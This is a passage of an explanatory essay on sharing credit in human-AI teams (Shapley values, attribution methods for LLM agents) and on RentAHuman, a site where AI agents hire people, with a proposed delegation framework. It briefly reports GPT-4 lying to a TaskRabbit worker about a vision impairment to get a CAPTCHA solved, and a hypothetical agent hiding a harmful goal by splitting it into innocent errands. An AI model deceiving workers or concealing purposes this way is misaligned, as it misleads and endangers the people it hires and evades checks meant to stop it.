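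Requiring a core division wouldn't make the system fair, though. Every coalition must include the node where the task started. If every other node has an equally cheap substitute, the starting node is in the same position as the agent's owner in the first example, and the core gives it the entire surplus.

Dividing the surplus by Shapley value would bring back the problem of false names. If none of the three nodes can be replaced, each gets a third, or about 1.25 units. One of them provides both the image reading and the diagnosis, and registering these as two nodes would raise its share to half, or 1.87 units. An open network in which organisations describe their own agents would need a way to check who owns each node before it could use this rule safely.

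### Working out the shares

All these calculations assume that somebody knows v(S) for every coalition. A team of three has only seven coalitions, but a team of 20 has more than a million. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley vector* gives a version of the formula that needs each coalition only once:

φᵢ = sum over all S that include i of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

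Here |S| is the number of workers in S. The formula is much shorter than a list of all the orders, of which a team of 20 has about 2.4 quintillion, but the number of coalitions still doubles with every new worker. A simple rule for v(S) doesn't necessarily make the calculation easier. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) cites a proof that computing the Shapley value is "#P-complete" when each player has a certain number of votes and a coalition wins by reaching a quota. This means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and nobody expects to find a method that is always fast.

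The usual remedy is to sample orders at random and average what each worker adds. In the team with two checkers, Asha adds €60 in one order out of six and nothing in the rest, so her average is €10. An estimate of this from 100 random orders would typically be off by about €2.20, and one from 10,000 orders by about €0.22. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled, and the size of the team doesn't affect it if the spread in what a worker adds stays the same. But one order of 20 agents can require 20 runs of the job, each with one more agent than the last.

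The operator of a human team can't rerun last Tuesday without Asha, so v(S) is mostly guesswork. Software agents can repeat a job, but Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that removing one agent changes what all the later agents read, and that language models may answer differently on a second run even if no agent is removed. Their method uses a single run. A language model breaks the final answer into the parts that earn marks, then traces each part back to the agents whose work it depended on. Agents that were jointly necessary for a part share its marks equally.

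In a team of three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7% fewer calls to the models than testing every coalition, the reduction that would come from doing one run instead of seven. Its ranking of the agents mostly agreed with the full calculation's (rank correlation 0.81). Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same shares under certain conditions, including that no agent's work hides what another could have done.

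That condition fails in the team with two checkers. If Asha does the checking while Ben waits, the record of the run shows that the report depended on the agent and Asha. The single-run method would give them €30 each and Ben nothing, while the Shapley value gives the agent €40 and Asha and Ben €10 each. Asha might well prefer the single-run method, since it doesn't account for Ben's ability to replace her.

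A checker could also do badly under it. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which an agent contributed little to the content of the answer but could do great damage by failing. If Asha reads a correct draft and changes nothing, a method that traces content may credit her with little of the final report, even though the client would not have paid without her check.

Other researchers use Shapley values to make agents cooperate. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language models redistribute their rewards so that helping the group also benefits the individual agent. In a long task, an agent often can't tell what its contribution will be worth, so the agents estimate the value of their contributions and bargain over it. Each agent's share then depends partly on its negotiating skill, which the Shapley value was supposed to leave out.

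Developers can also use the shares as a training signal instead of a payment. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes turning each agent's credit for a result into feedback for further training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams in which one model plans and others carry out the steps. On four tests of research and question answering, teams trained this way did 23.66% better on average than single agents and 14.05% better than other multi-agent systems.

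Nobody receives money in this kind of training, so the shares don't have to be fair to the agents' owners, and a developer can judge them by whether the team improves. An operator who used the same shares to set pay would need a much better reason to trust them, especially if some of the workers were people.

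## AI agents that hire people online, and a proposal for governing delegation

The core and the Shapley value concern workers who can bargain over what a team earns. Someone hired for a single errand usually has no team and can only accept or refuse the price offered. RentAHuman, a website whose slogans include "Give your AI a body", launched in February 2026. It lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel.

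### From posting to payment

An agent connects to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models operate outside software. According to RentAHuman's instructions for agents, it can register with a name and an email address and needs no human operator. Hiring then takes four steps:

1. The agent posts a task with a description, an estimated length and a price. One example offers $35 for an hour's work collecting a package from a post office. A single posting can hire up to 500 people.
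2. People apply, and the agent accepts or rejects them.
3. The customer pays the money into escrow, where it stays until the work is done.
4. The worker sends proof, such as a photo, and the hirer approves it and releases the money.

In one of the site's examples, the money goes to the worker automatically two days after the deadline if the hirer does nothing. A dissatisfied hirer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the site's staff decide.

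Escrow protects people only once somebody has hired them. For some photo and video tasks, people upload the files instead of an application, so they do the work before anyone has hired them. Customers with "enterprise" accounts can skip escrow and pay after confirming that the work is complete.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report that one of them applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. This was a single attempt. However, 35 of the 37 listings they found with the status "completed" showed no hired worker.

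### Many profiles, few jobs

At the start of December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no count of completed tasks. Independent counts found far fewer listings than profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 workers. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 advertised an actual task, and hirers had already cancelled 404 of those. Some searches failed, so the full number of listings was probably higher.

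One listing can have many places, and the 303 listings in February had 12,049. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many were filled. They write that 295 listings were at least partly filled, but their breakdown treats 295 as the number of filled places, which would be 2.4% of the total. One of their tables gives 0.8%. Either percentage is more plausible than 295 partly filled listings, since only 48 listings had the status "assigned" or "partially filled". The median listing had 29 applications. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer worked on the site for two days that month and earned nothing.

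Most of the hirers also seem to be people. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said so in an interview with El País (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). The same article describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, an artist who was trying out the site, paid the $70.

| Evidence on who posts | People | AI agents or software | Unclear |
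|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on 779 listings, May | 676 | 72 | 31 |
| Channel used for 303 listings, February | 204 (website) | 99 (software) | |

Neither row is a count of autonomous agents. Users or the platform set the labels, and outsiders can't verify them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", although 99 had come through software channels. The channel doesn't show who posted a listing either, because people can post through software and agents can operate the website. The share of hirers that act without human direction is unknown.

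### What the hired person does not know

In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. An agent on RentAHuman may not need to lie, because the listing may already describe the agent as human.

Workers may also not know what a task is for. Pérez Colomé found a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it without being given a reason.

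It may have been harmless, but JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an opinion piece by a lawyer, explains how such errands could hide a harmful goal. In its hypothetical example, an agent splits the goal into small, innocent-looking tasks for people who never meet, so that only the agent and whoever instructed it can see the whole. Mehta and Deshkumar found real listings with dubious purposes, such as creating accounts in bulk or standing in for somebody at job interviews, but workers could at least see the problem with those tasks.

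The hirer often learns a good deal about the worker. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31% of listings required proof of identity, 27% required video and 24% required the worker to use or verify an online account. Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

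It is unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. An agent can't be a party to a contract, so the contract must bind its developer, the account holder or the platform, and JURIST points out that RentAHuman doesn't specify which when it says that agents "hire" people. Criminal liability is even harder to assign because it usually depends on what somebody intended or knew, and the person who deployed an agent may never have seen the instruction it wrote.

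JURIST also argues that the worker may count as an employee, since software that specifies every detail of a task exercises a lot of control. But a ten-minute errand for an unknown customer looks very different from a job in other ways. The EU's Platform Work Directive may not settle much, because its duties fall on the platform, and on RentAHuman the customer's own agent may choose the worker.

### Splitting a job until somebody can check it

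In the month RentAHuman launched, three researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for agents that pass work to other agents and to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. The researchers acknowledge that current systems in which AI delegates to people neglect those people's welfare. They support the framework with argument and report no experiment.

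A hypothetical errand shows how it would work. A client of Asha's team has sent a signed contract to a post office in Porto, and Asha asks the team's AI agent to collect it. The agent passes the errand to another company's booking agent, which hires Clara, who lives nearby.

Before anybody is hired, the team's agent has to divide the errand. Under what the paper calls "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent must split the task further. "Get the contract" becomes three smaller tasks:

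| Task | Who does it | How the agent checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the parcel | Clara | The post office's tracking record |
| Photograph the signature page | Clara | Another agent compares it with the client's copy |
| Send the parcel on | Clara | The courier's tracking number |

The rule has some merit, because buyers in the simulated market Diagon were worst at judging partly successful work, and small tasks with clear tests leave less room for such mistakes. But many useful tasks don't divide well into checkable pieces. If Asha wanted somebody to find out whether the client was happy, splitting the job this way could produce a completed questionnaire that doesn't answer her question.

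Tomašev and colleagues then propose markets in which people and agents bid for each task, much as in the contract net protocol. The booking agent should weigh price, speed, privacy and the risk of failure, though the paper gives no formula. The agent could add the expected cost of a failure to each bid, as in the fraud checks. Suppose Clara bids €35 and has a long record, while Davi bids €25 and has none. If losing the contract would cost €200, and the agent estimates the risk of this at 2% for Clara and 10% for Davi, Clara is cheaper overall (€39 against €45) and gets the job.

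Before Clara starts, she and the booking agent agree on the proof, the deadline and how often she will report. Tomašev and colleagues want these contracts to protect the worker as rigorously as the hirer, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. Clara might get €10 if Asha cancels after Clara has set out. She would get €35 for an hour's work only if the errand took an hour, and the framework sets no minimum rate.

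### Authority, monitoring and liability down the chain

Each party in the chain passes on only the authority that the next one needs. Asha's agent may have access to her email and the client's files, but the booking agent gets only the parcel number and a letter of authorisation. The letter lets Clara collect only that parcel, on that day. If the booking agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on.

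The booking agent checks Clara's work and sends a digitally signed report up the chain. Asha's agent checks the signature but doesn't monitor Clara, so it has to trust the booking agent's checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body should certify those checks. This arrangement could mean fewer parties watching Clara. But the researchers also recommend continuous monitoring for long or critical tasks, which could mean constant location tracking for a person on an errand.

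When the parcel arrives, the booking agent gives Clara a signed certificate that she completed the task. Her *reputation* is the public record of such results, while *trust* is each hirer's private judgment of whether that record is good enough for a particular job. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that workers could build a record by accepting only easy tasks, and suggest separate certificates for separate skills. They also expect some hirers to report false failures to damage a competitor. Their answer to disputed work involves deposits:

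1. Clara puts down a deposit before she starts, say €5.
2. The work counts as successful unless the hirer challenges it within a set period.
3. To challenge it, the hirer has to put down a matching deposit.
4. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

The hirer's deposit would help Clara, because a hirer who refused to pay her could lose it. Requiring a deposit from workers too would deter a dishonest agent with many identities, but it would also make people who are short of money pay before they can work.

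Suppose the contract disappears after Clara collects it, and the team loses €200. Asha's team has no agreement with Clara, so it claims the €200 from the booking company, which can't avoid liability by blaming her. The company may then claim the money from Clara under its own contract with her. She could lose nearly six times her fee, even though she had no say in how the agents planned the errand.

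Long chains make it hard for the person at the top to know who is doing the work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent can't legally accept liability, so its owner would have to. It is unclear whether the booking company could then pass a loss on to Clara. The paper calls the liability "non-transitive", which might mean that it could not, but the stated purpose is to insure the user, and elsewhere the paper lets each party recover losses from the next one down. To protect Clara, a contract would have to cap her liability explicitly.

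The researchers warn against putting people into a delegation chain merely to take the blame. M. C. Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The researchers are mainly concerned about experts who supervise AI systems without real control, but Clara would be in a similar position if she carried the risk of somebody else's plan.

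### Giving people work to keep their skills

An allocator that always picks the cheapest competent worker will send more and more routine work to AI agents. People would then handle only the unusual cases, without the practice that routine work gives them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an allocator should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise give to an agent. The evidence on whether people lose skill this way is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed, but giving them some practice can cost little.

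In Asha's team, giving Ben the drafting once a month would add four hours to that day's work without raising the heaviest load. That might be a low-effort way to make sure somebody besides the agent can still write a report.

The researchers also want allocators to track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond it, with less help from AI as they improve. This would address a problem in the Swedish mammography trial, where less experienced radiologists could not read scans alone. The proposal would do much less for people hired for single errands. A company has a reason to train staff it expects to keep, but a booking agent that may never hire Clara again has little reason to train her.

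### What exists and what is missing

Some of these safeguards are already at least partly available. The table's remarks about technical standards come from Tomašev and colleagues (February 2026).

| Safeguard | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment set aside in advance | Escrow on RentAHuman | Independent panels for disputes |
| Limits on authority | Spending controls, and signed permission to spend in the payment standard AP2 | Support in MCP for passing narrower permissions down a chain |
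| Proof of completion | Photos, tracking records and software tests | A required check in A2A, a standard for communication between agents, which accepts a task as complete once it is marked so |
| Reputation | Reviews on individual sites | Trusted bodies to issue certificates that many markets accept |
| Liability | Ordinary contracts and general law | Firebreaks, and insurance for people hired by agents |

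Software developers could add most of the missing technical features, but independent panels, certifying bodies and insurance need institutions that nobody has yet built for this purpose. Funding them would be a serious difficulty when a job is worth €9. The framework exempts short, predictable, low-risk tasks because the burden of the checks would outweigh their benefit. Many errands on RentAHuman would probably be exempt, so the people who do them might get none of the new protections.

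Hidden purposes are a deeper problem, which the framework may make worse. The walk outside Porto's city hall is easy to check, since the video shows whether the person did it. It would therefore pass the test for delegation even if the walker were told nothing about its purpose. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need little background information are easier to give to less trusted workers. They also concede that malicious intent is hard to detect in an isolated task, because it may appear only when somebody combines the results.

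Screening can catch cruder cases. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of their 303 listings, only one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so new listings would be a harder test. Rules applied to one listing at a time can't detect a plan spread across twenty. The platform has a better chance of finding such a plan because it can compare all the tasks from the same account, though a hirer could spread them over several accounts or sites.

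Low pay and sudden cancellation are easier to prevent. Glama's *reversecentaur-mcp* describes a similar service that enforces a minimum payment and charges hirers who cancel after they have a worker. A platform could also require every listing to name a legally responsible person or company and state the purpose of the task. A hirer could still lie about the purpose, but the worker would know whom to hold responsible. RentAHuman's standard customers use an ordinary online checkout, so a payment company already has a name for those who pay by card.
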